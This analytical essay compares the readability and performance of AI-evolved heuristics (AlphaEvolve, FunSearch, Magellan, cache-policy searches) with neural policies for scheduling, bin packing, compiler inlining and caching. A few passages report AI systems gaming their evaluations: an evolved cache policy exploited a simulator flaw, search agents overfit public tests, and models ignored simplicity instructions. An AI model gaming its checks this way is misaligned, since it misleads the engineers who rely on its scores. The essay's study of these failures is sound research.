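Each of the four terms has a weight of 1, with no explanation in the code. In Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running applications across many machines, operators set an explicit weight for each resource. Kubernetes' *Resource Bin Packing* includes a sample configuration in which CPU and memory have a weight of 1 and two other resources have a weight of 3. Those weights need justification as much as AlphaEvolve's do, but an operator can at least see which numbers to adjust.

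The caption in the white paper describes the function as "tailored to Google's workloads and capacity", but the code contains no number measured from either. Its only written constant is −1.0, which reverses the sign. Any tailoring must therefore be in the choice of terms, and the code doesn't show which feature of Google's workloads favored them. Comparing the function with the rule it evolved from might help, but Google hasn't published that rule, and Novikov and colleagues add nothing about the function in their May 2026 update.

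Nobody can derive the 0.7% gain from the formula, because the gain depends on the mix of jobs, the machines and the performance of the old rule. A neural network's weights would not contain that information either, so the same limit applies to reading any scheduling policy.

A reader also cannot tell how the score combines with Borg's other objectives. In 2015 these included evicting as few tasks as possible, choosing machines that already had a job's software, and spreading tasks across power supplies. Ling and colleagues report that for virtual machines, Borg compares hosts on one objective at a time and moves to the next only to break a tie, with packing among the last. If Borg applies AlphaEvolve's rule at a similar stage, the rule decides only between machines that tie on every more important objective, and the size of a score doesn't matter beyond ranking those machines. If Borg instead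 adds the scores together, the −20.1 in the batch-job example could outweigh all the other objectives.

Borg also saves time by scoring only some of the machines. According to Verma and colleagues, it examines machines in random order until it has found "enough" feasible ones, and it reuses a machine's old score if the machine's free resources have changed only a little. So an engineer with the formula and a complete snapshot of a cell could compute every machine's score exactly and still not know where the job would go.

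Predictability therefore depends on what the engineer is trying to predict. The engineer can tell from the code how long Google's rule takes to run, because it has no loops and the work of scoring one machine never grows, whatever the job. This is useful to know because AI-evolved programs can be slower than the code they replace. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for valid workloads on which 30 AI-evolved systems programs did worse than the human-written originals, and found 49 distinct weaknesses, 25 of which were slower running times.

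Zhou and colleagues had started by reading the code themselves. The original program, 45 lines long, assigned AI models to graphics processors (GPUs) in a single pass. One evolved version had 456 lines. Another had only 66, but the researchers noticed that it scanned all the GPUs again for each candidate GPU, so its running time grows with the square of the number of GPUs. They also suspected that both versions relied on patterns in the benchmark. Experiments confirmed both concerns and showed how serious they were, which reading alone had not.

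A careful reader can find similar reasons to be suspicious of Google's rule. The formula has no terms for disk space, GPUs or how long a job will run. A five-minute job and a five-month job with the same needs therefore get the same score. Of the virtual machines that Ling and colleagues studied, 88% lasted less than an hour, but the rest used 98% of the resources. A change in the mix of short and long jobs could affect how well the rule packs jobs without changing any scores.

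Reading the formula does not show how much such a shift would hurt performance. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (2024) points out that one bad input rarely shows why a heuristic failed, and uses first fit, which is even simpler than Google's rule, as one of its examples. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (2023) presents MetaOpt, a tool that takes a description of a heuristic and uses a mathematical solver to look for inputs on which it falls far behind the optimum. With MetaOpt, researchers found that a heuristic already in production for routing network traffic could need 30% more capacity than the optimum, and the patterns in the bad inputs helped them repair it. Google's formula is short enough to describe to such a tool, but the white paper reports no search of this kind.

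Google's 0.7% is an average, and averages can conceal these failures. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had a language model write heuristics for admitting requests to a GPU. Heuristics selected for average improvement beat first-come, first-served by about 30% overall but did worse on 7.5% of the request streams, mostly short ones.

The test closest to Google's problem had a more reassuring result. When Karimi and colleagues packed virtual machines from Microsoft's Azure cloud by CPU and memory, heuristics chosen for their average performance still beat the baseline across the worst 5% of workloads. But on a synthetic version of the problem, none of their methods produced a heuristic that they could certify as better than first fit in the worst cases. Their certificates are statistical and apply only to the distribution of workloads tested,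 so a heuristic would need a new certificate if the workloads changed.

Reading the code did contribute to those certificates. Each one requires an upper limit on how much worse than the baseline a new heuristic could be, and Karimi and colleagues worked out these limits by hand from the generated programs and the workload constraints. In one task, they saw that two programs could make a worse decision only in the first group of arrivals, which capped the possible loss at a small number. Google could attempt something similar for its scheduling rule, but it would be harder because each placement affects all later ones, and the formula alone does not limit how those effects build up.

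### A network with the same two inputs

Some of these advantages come from the rule's small size, and a small neural network would share them. For example, a network that passes $x$ and $y$ through 16 hidden units and returns a score has 65 adjustable numbers. Nobody could spot a penalty for mismatch in those numbers, but with only two inputs, an engineer could plot the network's scores for all jobs that fit, just as Google plotted the formula. The plot would show a ridge of high scores near the diagonal, and the engineer could see that machines the job fits exactly rank below roomier ones.

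The engineer could also check the network on a fine grid of inputs and bound how much the score can change between neighboring points. That would support nearly the same guarantees as the algebra. The network would have no variable names that could mislead a reader. It would also return a finite score for a job that requests no CPU, which is better than a crash, although the score might be arbitrary.

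A trained network would lack an explanation that a person can derive and remember. The formula separates exactly into room and mismatch, and it treats CPU and memory alike for every input, whereas a network would do so only approximately unless its designers built the symmetry in. The network would also be harder to adjust. An engineer can double the importance of room in the formula by writing a 2 in front of $x + y$, but would have to retrain the network or add a correction outside it to get the same effect. Another option is symbolic regression, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes as a search for short formulas that people can inspect directly. Fitting such a formula to the network's scores might well recover something like AlphaEvolve's rule.

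As Lipton argued, size can matter more than the type of model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) even counts a network with a single unit as simulatable.

The formula and the network differ even less in ease of deployment. The formula needs only four numbers that Borg already has and no extra software, so Google's claim is easy to believe. But Google has also put a learned model into the same scheduler. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a model that predicts how long virtual machines will last, which engineers compiled into the Borg program and released like any other code change. Its median response time is 9 microseconds. That model is built from decision trees, but a 65-number network could be compiled in and released the same way. The formula would have a large advantage only over a policy that needed its own servers or special hardware.

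The comparison changes once the network has more inputs. A flat plot can show all of the behavior of AlphaEvolve's function because its first two calculations reduce four numbers to two shares. A network that received the four raw numbers would need many plots. One that also took in the queue of waiting jobs and the state of every machine in a cell could not be plotted in full, and an engineer could only sample its behavior.

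## What outside experts found when they read evolved heuristics

A page of algebra can explain what Google's scheduling rule rewards, but one published rule is little evidence for judging evolved code in general. Outsiders have had more code to examine from FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor. Romera-Paredes and colleagues printed several of FunSearch's bin-packing rules in full and wrote that its programs tend to be interpretable.

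Herrmann and Pallez, two scheduling researchers in France, checked that claim in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) by trying to work out how the rules function. They concluded that the rules are human-readable but "remain largely opaque even to domain experts". This conclusion covers three rules that varied widely in difficulty, and they found one of them fairly easy to understand.

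In FunSearch's version of the problem, items arrive one at a time, and a program must immediately put each into a bin without knowing what comes next. Once placed, items never leave. FunSearch evolved only the function that scores the bins with enough room for an item, and each item goes into the bin with the highest score.

### c12, a rule with dead branches

FunSearch evolved the rule c12 for bins that hold 150 units and items with whole-number sizes from 20 to 100, all equally likely. The score depends only on how much space the item would leave in the bin. The code has eleven branches, one for each of ten cut-offs and a final "else".

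| Space left in the bin | Score | Can this bin be chosen? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 4–5 | 2 | Yes |
| 6–7 | 1 | Yes |
| 8–9 | 0.9 | Never |
| 10–12 | 0.95 | Never |
| 13–15 | 0.97 | Never |
| 16–18 | 0.98 | Never |
| 19–20 | 0.98 | Never |
| 21 | 0.98 | Never |
| 22 or more | 0.99 | Yes, if no bin scores higher |

An empty bin is always available, and even the largest item leaves 50 units in it, so an empty bin always scores 0.99. A bin that scores less is never chosen. Herrmann and Pallez point out that a programmer could delete five of the six branches that return lower scores without changing any decision. The sixth has to stay because it marks where the range of unwanted gaps ends.

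The remaining policy is simple. If an item would leave 7 units or fewer free in a bin, it goes there. Otherwise it goes into the first bin on the list that would have at least 22 units left. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and the two open bins have 75 and 90 units free. Best fit would choose the first bin and leave a gap of 15, which no item can use because the smallest item is 20. c12 puts the item in the second bin and leaves a gap of 30, which may still fit another item.

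Herrmann and Pallez wrote a cleaner version of c12 that uses best fit for the tight bins and first fit for the roomy ones. On 1,000 random sequences of 500 items, it needed the same number of bins as c12 in 68.8% of cases and never differed by more than one. Both versions averaged 2.0% better than best fit. On sequences of fewer than 90 items, however, c12 did worse than best fit on average, because leaving gaps open helps only if enough items arrive to fill them.

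In tests by Karimi and colleagues, GPU-admission rules from a much newer model, Claude Opus 5, did badly on short request streams for a similar reason. The rules forecast how many requests were still to come and rejected low-value ones in the meantime. Reading the code was enough to spot this gamble. When the researchers changed the search to penalize bad outcomes, it produced rules that limited the number of early rejections.

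### c14, where reading was not enough

FunSearch evolved another rule, c14, for bins of capacity 100 and items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, with many middling items and few small ones. c14 is only a few lines long. For an item of size $s$ and a bin with $b$ units free, it first computes

$$f(b) = \frac{(b-c)^2}{s} + \frac{b^2}{s^2} + \frac{b^2}{s^3}$$

where $c$ is the free space in the emptiest bin, normally 100. It then reverses the sign for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. Herrmann and Pallez could follow the code up to this point. If the item fits some bin exactly, that bin wins, and if not, the emptiest bin usually does. But the last step subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

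A bin's place in the list can now change the decision, even though it is unrelated to how well an item fits. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when two open bins have 50 and 70 units free, with empty bins after them in the list. The values of $f$ are 64.1 for the bin with 50 free, 25.6 for the bin with 70 free and 6.4 for an empty bin.

| Order of the open bins | Score of the bin with 50 free | Score of the bin with 70 free | Score of the first empty bin | Choice |
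|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, then 70 | −64.1 | 38.5 | 19.2 | The bin with 70 free |
| 70, then 50 | −38.5 | −25.6 | 57.7 | A new bin |

Anyone with a calculator can reproduce these scores, so c14 is simulatable in Lipton's sense. But it is not decomposable, because the subtraction has no intuitive meaning.

Herrmann and Pallez then ran c14 alongside worst fit on 50,000 items and compared their decisions one by one. When both rules used a partly filled bin, they usually picked the same one, but c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit did not. In most of those cases, worst fit had left a gap of less than about 20 units. Herrmann and Pallez concluded that c14 roughly uses an exact fit if there is one, otherwise the emptiest open bin that would keep more than 20 units free, and otherwise a new bin. The example with the two orders shows that this is only an approximation. The threshold of about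 20 does not appear in the code.

They wrote that a black-box algorithm would have required the same work. That is a slight overstatement, because they also say the formula gave them the idea of comparing c14 with worst fit. With a neural network, they would have had to guess which known rule to try. After that, they could have run the same experiments and learned just as much.

The third rule came from a later system called Evolution of Heuristics. The rule scores each bin without reference to its neighbors, but it combines exponentials, a square root and a bonus of 0.5 for any bin whose free space is more than four times the item's size. Herrmann and Pallez found it hard to explain. A misleading comment in the code describes the step containing the bonus as a way "to penalize large bins", but the bonus makes those bins more likely to be chosen. Nothing in the search would correct this comment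 or the misnamed variables in Google's rule.

Herrmann and Pallez set a demanding standard for interpretability, asking whether someone looking at the code could have predicted that it would beat best fit. Best fit itself might fail a similar test, because mathematicians needed proofs to establish its average performance when item sizes are uniformly distributed. In an earlier talk, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics* (July 2025), they called the same rules interpretable, but perhaps "not that easily". Whether the rules count as interpretable therefore depends largely on the definition. Herrmann and Pallez's evidence on the narrower question of whether the code alone explains c14's behavior is strong, but it comes from two readers who did not record how long the work took.

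### A replacement with two numbers

Herrmann and Pallez concluded that the evolved rules share one idea. If a gap is smaller than nearly all the items still to come, it is probably wasted, so a good rule closes a bin only when the bin is almost full. They turned this into a rule with two thresholds, $a$ and $b$:

1. If the item would leave at most $a$ units in some bin, use the tightest such bin.
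2. Otherwise, look only at bins that would keep at least $b$ units free, and choose among them by first fit, best fit or worst fit.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

On the items for which FunSearch evolved c12, the version with first fit, $a = 5$ and $b = 24$ beat best fit by 2.71% on average and c12 by 0.71%. On the Weibull items, the version with worst fit, $a = 1$ and $b = 21$ beat best fit by 3.39%, c14 by 0.12% and the rule from Evolution of Heuristics by 0.15%. All the runs, including the search for good thresholds, took a few minutes on a laptop.

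The margins over the evolved rules are small. What Herrmann and Pallez could do once they knew why the rules worked is more impressive. In the talk, they suggested setting the thresholds $a$ to $x/3$ and $b$ to $x+1$ when sizes are uniformly distributed from $x$ upward. For items of 20 and up, this gives about 7 and 21, almost exactly the boundaries in c12. They could also describe how the rule fails. On a stream of items smaller than $b$, it can need $c/(c-b)$ times as many bins as the optimum, where $c$ is now the capacity of a bin. With a capacity of 150 and $b = 24$, that is 19% more bins.

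Because Romera-Paredes and colleagues had published c12, two outsiders, Herrmann and Pallez, could identify its dead branches, simplify it, explain its gain and write a slightly better rule. This is the best evidence for readable code in the exchange. FunSearch also deserves part of the credit, because Herrmann and Pallez concede that it helped to know in advance that something better than best fit existed.

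Tuning c12 without this understanding went badly. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) gave c12's constants to an automatic tuner with a budget of 5,000 evaluations. The tuned version did worse than the original, and about as well as best fit, on all four test sets with the item sizes c12 had evolved for. The tuner worked from only five sequences, so the comparison was not quite fair. Still, Herrmann and Pallez had an easier task because they had learned from reading c12 that only two boundaries mattered.

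Herrmann and Pallez also tested their rule on other item sizes, where it beat every evolved rule. But they chose new thresholds for each distribution and left c12 and c14 unchanged. The result shows that their rule is easy to adapt, but they acknowledge that a fixed pair of thresholds would not cope with unfamiliar data.

### The same rules on unfamiliar data

Sim and colleagues, at Edinburgh Napier University, ran a broader test of how evolved rules generalize. They applied five evolved rules, including c12 and c14, and five classic ones to 6,064 packing problems from 12 collections, and measured how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum.

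Best fit ranked first overall and c14 ranked last. On 10,000 items from the kind of distribution it had evolved for, c14 used only 0.37% more bins than the theoretical minimum, against 4.00% for best fit. But across the 12 collections, c14 used an average of 113.21% more bins than the minimum, against 5.85% for best fit. A reader could not learn this from the constants or comments in the code.

c12 came second. Herrmann and Pallez cite Sim and colleagues for the finding that evolved rules fail on other data, but Sim and colleagues name c12 as an exception.

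The code suggests why c12 did well. Its thresholds are fixed at 7 and 21 units, but many of the test problems had bins with capacities from 1,000 to 1.5 million. Gaps of 21 units or less are rare in bins that large, so nearly every bin scores 0.99 and the item goes into the first one with room. c12 then behaves like first fit, which copes well with most data. Anyone can work this out from the table of scores, but it means that c12's good ranking is weak evidence that the evolved idea generalizes.

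### What the search leaves in the code

Studying the search itself may show how dead branches like those in c12 get into a program and survive. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collecting 121 runs of four open-source systems that work in broadly the same way as AlphaEvolve. The runs used five language models and covered six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and together they produced 10,672 different programs.

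A language model labeled every edit with one or more of nine types. To check the labels, a researcher marked 200 edits without seeing the model's answers and chose exactly the same set of types for 74.5% of them. Changing numbers was the most common type of edit. Replacing a core part of the algorithm was less common but had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score.

On the mathematical problems, the best program typically had 1.7 times as many numerical constants as the starting program but only 1.33 times as many lines. Pelleriti and colleagues also used a standard optimizer to adjust only the numbers in programs from the middle of runs, with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. Much of the later evolution therefore achieved no more than ordinary tuning could.

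In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. Pelleriti and colleagues then took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program during a run, and gave each one to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original score.

An engineer who finds an odd constant in a colleague's program can usually assume that the colleague had a reason for it. In an evolved program, the constant may be there only because that version happened to score well, and another run might have produced different code with a similar score. Readers of evolved code therefore can't assume that every line has a purpose.

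Pelleriti and colleagues did not study AlphaEvolve or any rule in live operation, so the exact percentages may not carry over. Their contest results are also a reason to be cautious about scores. Two of the four systems overfit on at least 30% of the problems with hidden tests available. On one problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests.

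### Newer rules and newer models

FunSearch's bin-packing rules date from 2023 and came from Codey, a Google code model now several generations old. Better models have not automatically produced clearer rules. In *X-evolve*, Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeat the argument that heuristics are easier to understand and debug than neural networks, but they did not test it on readers. They could explain their own bin-packing rule in a few sentences, as a preference for best fit with extra rewards for nearly full bins. But they dropped FunSearch's preference for shorter programs, because current models are too verbose for it to work, and they told the model not to write comments.

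The bin-packing rule in *HiFo-Prompt* (2025) has plenty of comments, but engineers cannot predict from reading the code which of two similar bins it will choose. The rule is deliberately random. It multiplies part of each bin's score by a fresh random number with a standard deviation of 20%, so two runs on the same items can end differently.

*TIDE* (2026) prints a longer rule whose comments do make its purpose clear. The rule keeps a running estimate of the smallest item and penalizes gaps smaller than that estimate, which is the idea Herrmann and Pallez had to extract from c12. But an engineer needs the history of earlier items to compute any score, and the estimate isn't a true minimum. If the estimate is 20 and an item of size 100 arrives, it rises to 28, and the rule starts to penalize gaps that an item of size 20 could fill.

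Sometimes an expert understands evolved code because the idea is old. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) describes a search that produced FF, an established planning heuristic, although the prompts had not included it as an example. The researchers concluded that the language models had memorized FF. Anyone who knows FF can draw on everything published about it, which nobody could do for c14.

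The most promising development is in how newer systems search. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a language model can run its own experiments before it submits a program. Peng and colleagues tried this on the packing problem c12 was evolved for. On a standard test set, the resulting rules used on average 2.9% to 4.1% more bins than a theoretical minimum, depending on the model. The FunSearch rule used 5.3% more, and best fit used 5.8% more.

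They describe one run in detail. The model generated 400 sequences of items and measured where best fit wasted space. Bins with gaps of less than 20 units accounted for 58% of the waste. The model then estimated how much space a bin with a given amount free would eventually waste, and wrote a rule that puts each item where it reduces the expected waste most. The finished rule stores these estimates as a curve through 13 fitted points, which would mean little to someone who saw only the code. The explanation is in the log, and an engineer can check it by repeating the measurements.

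Herrmann and Pallez had to reconstruct such an explanation after the fact. If search systems routinely kept records like this one, engineers would have much more than the code to work from. The only evidence so far is one commit that the system's makers chose as an illustration, and nobody has tested whether the log helps other people understand the rule.

### How much of this applies to Google's rule

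c14 is about as short as Google's scheduling rule, so length does not explain why one is harder to understand than the other. Google's rule scores each machine on its own, contains no fitted constants and separates neatly into room and mismatch. It has nothing like c14's subtraction of a neighbor's score. The verdict on c14 therefore does not carry over to Google's formula, which is closer to c12 in how well a reader can follow it.

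The performance of Google's heuristic is also difficult to explain. Herrmann and Pallez could explain c12's gain because they knew the item sizes. The cut-off at 21 makes sense only to someone who knows the smallest item is 20. Google has not published the corresponding facts about its jobs and machines, so outsiders cannot explain the 0.7% gain in the same way.

Other findings are specific to the packing problem. In FunSearch's version, a gap too small for any item stays unusable, but in a data center the gap grows again when a neighboring job ends. A data center also has no last item, so c12's weakness on short sequences has no exact counterpart there. c14's collapse on other data is a reason to test any evolved rule on unfamiliar workloads, but Google's measurements on live machines are better evidence about Google's rule than any findings about FunSearch's rules.

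Herrmann and Pallez also show the value of having experts rewrite the winning program after the search, a step Google does not mention. Rewriting c12 produced a shorter, better understood and slightly more efficient rule. Google's scheduling rule may be too simple to gain much from this. The code for tiling, cache replacement and Spanner's compaction might gain more, but Google has not published it, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it looks more like c12 or c14.

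## Experiments that compare evolved code with neural policies

Google has not described the neural policy that lost to AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, but it has published a comparison from its compiler, the software that turns source code into programs a machine can run. In *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and Cornell University used AlphaEvolve to write decision rules for the compiler. Google already had a neural network in production for one of those decisions, so the researchers could compare it directly with AlphaEvolve's rule.

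### A neural network inside the compiler

The compiler is LLVM, a widely used open-source project, and it must decide which function calls to inline, or replace with a copy of the function's code. If only one place calls the function, the compiler can then delete the original, and the program shrinks. If fifty places call it, inlining all of them creates fifty copies. Inlining can also allow further savings, for example when a call always passes a zero that makes half of the copied code unnecessary. Each decision changes the code that later decisions depend on, and finding the best combination is intractable in general, as it is for bin packing.

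LLVM's engineers spent years hand-tuning a heuristic for deciding which function calls to inline. Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021) replaced it with a neural network in *MLGO*. For each call, the compiler gives the network a few numbers, such as how many places call the function and how many of the arguments are constants, and the network outputs a decision on whether to inline it. One early version had 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 40 and 20 units. The team first trained a network to imitate the manual heuristic, then improved it by reinforcement learning, with smaller code as the reward.

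Engineers convert the trained network to native code and build it into LLVM, so compiler users need no extra software. In the team's measurements, this added about 1% to the time to compile a large file and 0.08% to the size of the compiler. The network decides only whether to inline a call. As in Borg, ordinary code checks which choices are allowed, so a bad decision makes the program bigger but not incorrect.

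Trofin and colleagues deliberately gave up on making the policy comprehensible. They argued that a written heuristic can combine only a limited number of features because people have to maintain it, and that a network doesn't have this limit. They planned to debug the network without reading it, by having engineers add the failing case to the training data and retrain. If that failed, the engineers would look for information missing from the inputs, and only then call in a machine-learning specialist. In an emergency, they could go back to an older network or use the manual heuristic for the affected file. The team acknowledged in 2021 that it had little experience with these repairs.

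Google went on to use the approach widely. Trofin, in *ML Guided Optimizations (‘MLGO’)*, says that the operating system Fuchsia began using it in about 2020 and Chrome on Android in mid-2022. Qian and Trofin (2022), in *MLGO*, report that it cut the size of Fuchsia's compiled C++ code by 6.3%, and Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*, mention savings of up to 20% across Google's projects. A second network helps decide which values a program keeps in the processor's registers, its fastest storage. According to Qian and Trofin, that network let large data-center applications handle 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second, and the gain lasted for months. Google Search and other services use it. When Google praised readable code as essential for its scheduler, it was therefore already compiling Search with a network that its engineers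 had chosen not to make readable.

### Magellan's results

Magellan, the system that Chen and colleagues built around AlphaEvolve, searches for inlining rules written in C++. AlphaEvolve proposes a rule, and Magellan rebuilds LLVM with it. Magellan then uses the new compiler to build one of Google's internal search applications. The score depends on the size of the finished application. The search began from a rule that never inlines.

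In one version, the rule could use only the same 38 predefined features as the neural network. In the other, it could call any of LLVM's analysis functions, and the search had to find the useful ones. Each search ran for a day and a half.

| Test | Size reduction with evolved code | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Search application, 38 predefined features | 4.27% | LLVM's manual heuristic |
| Search application, full access to LLVM | 5.23% | LLVM's manual heuristic |
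| Four monthly snapshots of the search application | 5.75% to 5.95% | The neural network, which did slightly worse |
| More than ten production programs | 8.79% on average | The neural network's 8.52% |

Giving the constants to a separate tuning program sped up the search. AlphaEvolve wrote only the logic, and the tuner tried ten sets of constants for each proposal. Magellan passed 5% in about five hours, and the share of invalid candidates fell from over 65% to 13%.

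The gap between 8.79% and 8.52% is about a quarter of a megabyte on a 100-megabyte program. Chen and colleagues report that the evolved rule won on most of the individual programs, but they give no error range for the averages. Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) had presented the same two averages in an October talk, also called *Magellan*, and fairly described them as "on par".

### An old network with a different reward

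Google had trained the network about two years before the comparison and, according to a slide from the talk, "didn't retrain it." LLVM and Google's applications had changed in the meantime. Qian and Trofin had found only slight degradation after three months, but that is weak evidence of how a network performs after two years. The four monthly snapshots cover the evolved rule for only a few months, so they don't show which approach degrades more slowly.

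The two policies also learned from different rewards. Earlier networks learned from the sizes of separately compiled pieces of code, whereas Magellan measured the complete program. These measures can differ because the tool that joins the pieces can discard unused code. The evolved rule therefore had the advantage of being trained on the quantity Google wanted to reduce.

A third difference, in inputs, weakens the claim that evolved code is as good as the network. The evolved rules that matched the network appear to have had full access to LLVM, which gave them information the network didn't have. With only the network's inputs, evolved code reached 4.27% on the search application. Chen and colleagues don't give the network's scores on the monthly snapshots, but if it was only slightly behind 5.75%, it probably beat the evolved rule that had the same inputs. That comparison is also uneven,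 because the network went through two long stages of training, while the rule evolved for a day and a half without the tuner.

Chen and colleagues emphasize that evolved code is easier to integrate than a neural policy. Adding a neural policy to a new part of a compiler means building an interface, choosing features and setting up training, whereas engineers can add an evolved rule as if a colleague had written it. Magellan also needs only hundreds of trial programs. These differences do save work, but mostly because the output is code, and nobody has to understand the rule to benefit. For inlining, Google had already integrated the neural network, and Magellan reused some of the same interfaces.

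In the talk, Chen and colleagues described the rule as ready for direct deployment with minimal manual work. Their January 2026 paper still calls the network "currently-used" and doesn't say that Google replaced it. At least by then, the readable rule had not replaced the unreadable network, despite a slightly better average. The delay was short, and Google may have switched since, but this is the closest thing to a public case of Google having both options with similar performance.

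### What an engineer learns from the inlining rule

Chen and colleagues print the full evolved rule, which has 143 lines of logic, compared with 2,115 in the manual heuristic. They warn that being shorter doesn't necessarily make the rule easier to maintain, because the manual heuristic also has to serve programs built for speed, and an evolved rule with that scope might be much longer.

The main steps are easy to follow:

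1. Inline any function with fewer than 10 instructions.
2. Inline a function of up to 150 instructions if the program uses it only once. Functions that never write to memory get a similar allowance.
3. For the rest, add up a complexity score, with 3 points for each call or branch, 2 for most memory and floating-point operations, and 1 for nearly everything else.
4. Inline the function if its complexity is below a threshold, which starts at 25 and moves up or down with various bonuses and penalties.

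Suppose a function has 40 instructions and a complexity of 60, and is called from three places. It has a label marking it to be kept small, which lowers the threshold by 20. One call passes two arguments, the second a constant. Each argument adds 7 and the constant adds another 10, for a threshold of 29, so the compiler does not inline the call. If that were the only call, step 2 would inline it. An engineer could explain this decision to a colleague in a minute, but could not explain the network's decisions this way.

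The bonuses are harder to interpret than they look. In LLVM, the arguments of a direct call must match the function's declared types. Every ordinary argument therefore earns the 7 points meant to reward an exact type match, and the penalties for mismatches never apply. The rule is simply counting arguments, though Chen and colleagues cite this bonus as one of its insights. No argument can receive the separate bonus for undefined values, because LLVM classes these values as constants and the rule has already rewarded them as such. Like the bin-packing rule c12, the inlining rule contains branches that could be deleted without changing any decision.

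The code also contains a faulty safeguard that could mislead anyone who edits it. Whenever the rule subtracts a penalty from the threshold, it takes the larger of zero and the result, apparently to keep the threshold from going negative. But the threshold is an unsigned integer, which can't be negative, so subtracting 6 from 5 gives 4,294,967,295, and the check keeps that value instead of zero.

With the published numbers this never happens, because the threshold cannot fall below 25 − 20 − 5 = 0. The final 5 is a penalty for functions with more than five blocks of code. If an engineer raised that penalty to 6, the rule would recommend inlining functions of any length that have the keep-small label, take no arguments and have several callers. Changing one number is the kind of local repair that is supposed to make code easy to debug. A careful C++ programmer could spot the fault by reading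 the code and fix it in one line, but the tests that selected the rule could not have revealed it.

Chen and colleagues call the code human-readable and point to its comments, several of which begin with "Crazy Idea". They did not test whether engineers could predict the rule's decisions, find a planted fault in it or change it safely.

### Searches that stalled on speed

Speed improvements are harder to test than size reductions because the evaluator has to run each program and timings are noisy. For speed, Chen and colleagues compared the evolved rules only with LLVM's manual heuristic, using Clang, a large program from the LLVM project, as the benchmark.

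Starting again from a rule that never inlines, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving after 60 rounds, when the compiled programs were still 2.4% slower than with the manual heuristic. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, given the same start, only matched the manual heuristic after 100 rounds and about a week. When it started from the best rule that Gemini 2.5 Pro had found, it beat the manual heuristic by 0.61%. The result therefore depended heavily on the starting program, not only on the strength of the model.

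The winning rule is also easy to read but easy to misread. Chen and colleagues say it inlines more aggressively at "hot" call sites, which usually means code that runs very often. In the rule's code, a call is hot if it runs more than one-eighth as often as the function around it, so an unconditional call counts as hot even in a function that the program almost never uses. The rule multiplies its threshold by 10 for hot calls.

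The tuner set that multiplier and the base threshold of 200 each to the highest value allowed. An engineer can see at once that higher values might do better and that the search should have a wider range, which no one could tell from a network's weights. But the tuner also chose a penalty of 22 for functions that call themselves. This number has no effect, because the surrounding code rejects those calls before the rule is applied, so trying to work out why 22 was a good value would waste an engineer's time.

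The researchers also tested AlphaEvolve on register allocation, though on a different decision from the one Google's network makes. AlphaEvolve's rule for the order in which to process values returns the same number for every value, so they are processed in their existing order. This rule is as readable as a policy can be, and it was 0.15% slower than the manual heuristic, which Chen and colleagues count as a match. But the network in production beats the manual rules for the decision it makes, and there is no result for evolved code on that decision.

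In the talk, Chen and colleagues called AlphaEvolve's performance ceiling an open research question. According to the later paper, it is also unclear when evolving code is better than training a neural policy, since both need many slow evaluations.

### Evolved caching rules and their missing rivals

There are more experiments on caching, because researchers can replay recorded requests in a simulator and count how often the cache lacks what a program needs. But most of these experiments don't include a neural policy.

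In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design replacement policies for processor caches. On recorded Google workloads, the best policy completed 8.2% more instructions per clock cycle than the traditional rule of discarding the least recently used data. The best earlier design, written by hand, gained 2.9%. The search took two days, as did the one behind the cache result that Novikov and colleagues announced in May 2026, so the two may be the same work. On an older, heavily studied benchmark, an 18-day search produced a policy that gained 8.0%, compared with 7.0% for the best earlier design.

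Gupta and colleagues did not run a neural policy and don't say why. In their review of earlier work, they note that policies that run a neural network inside the cache are complex to implement and add overhead. Those would be sensible engineering reasons to reject a neural policy, but they don't show whether a network would make better decisions.

The language models sometimes ignored instructions to keep the code simple and wrote policies that were hard to understand, so the researchers penalized long programs and discarded any that broke their limits. They say this made the results much easier to explain, but they don't report how well the longer programs scored. Those scores would have directly measured how much performance is lost by keeping the code readable.

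Even with these limits, reading one winning policy did not show which parts mattered. The team had to switch on the policy's four new mechanisms one at a time, and found that two of them supplied most of the gain. Another policy appeared to beat the best earlier design by 3% to 4%, but it was exploiting a simulator flaw that made some memory writes disappear. A neural policy trained in the same simulator could have learned to exploit the same flaw.

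*CACHEFORGE* (Mhapsekar, Aslrousta and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer to a neural comparison by testing evolved cache policies against rivals that included MPPPB, which uses a perceptron, a very simple neural network that adds up weighted evidence. The system generated 10,687 policies, and the best one completed 7.89% more instructions per cycle than MPPPB on five memory-intensive programs. Mhapsekar and colleagues discuss stronger neural designs from the literature but did not run them.

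They argue that writing a policy as C++ makes its causal logic transparent, but some of their own results contradict this. One of the evolved policies, SAGE-MPPPB, modifies MPPPB and keeps its perceptron, while others use reinforcement learning as they run. An engineer can read how such a policy updates its weights, but can't tell from the code alone what it will discard next week, because that depends on the weights it has by then. AlphaEvolve and similar systems can write code that learns, so evolved code and learned policies are not always alternatives.

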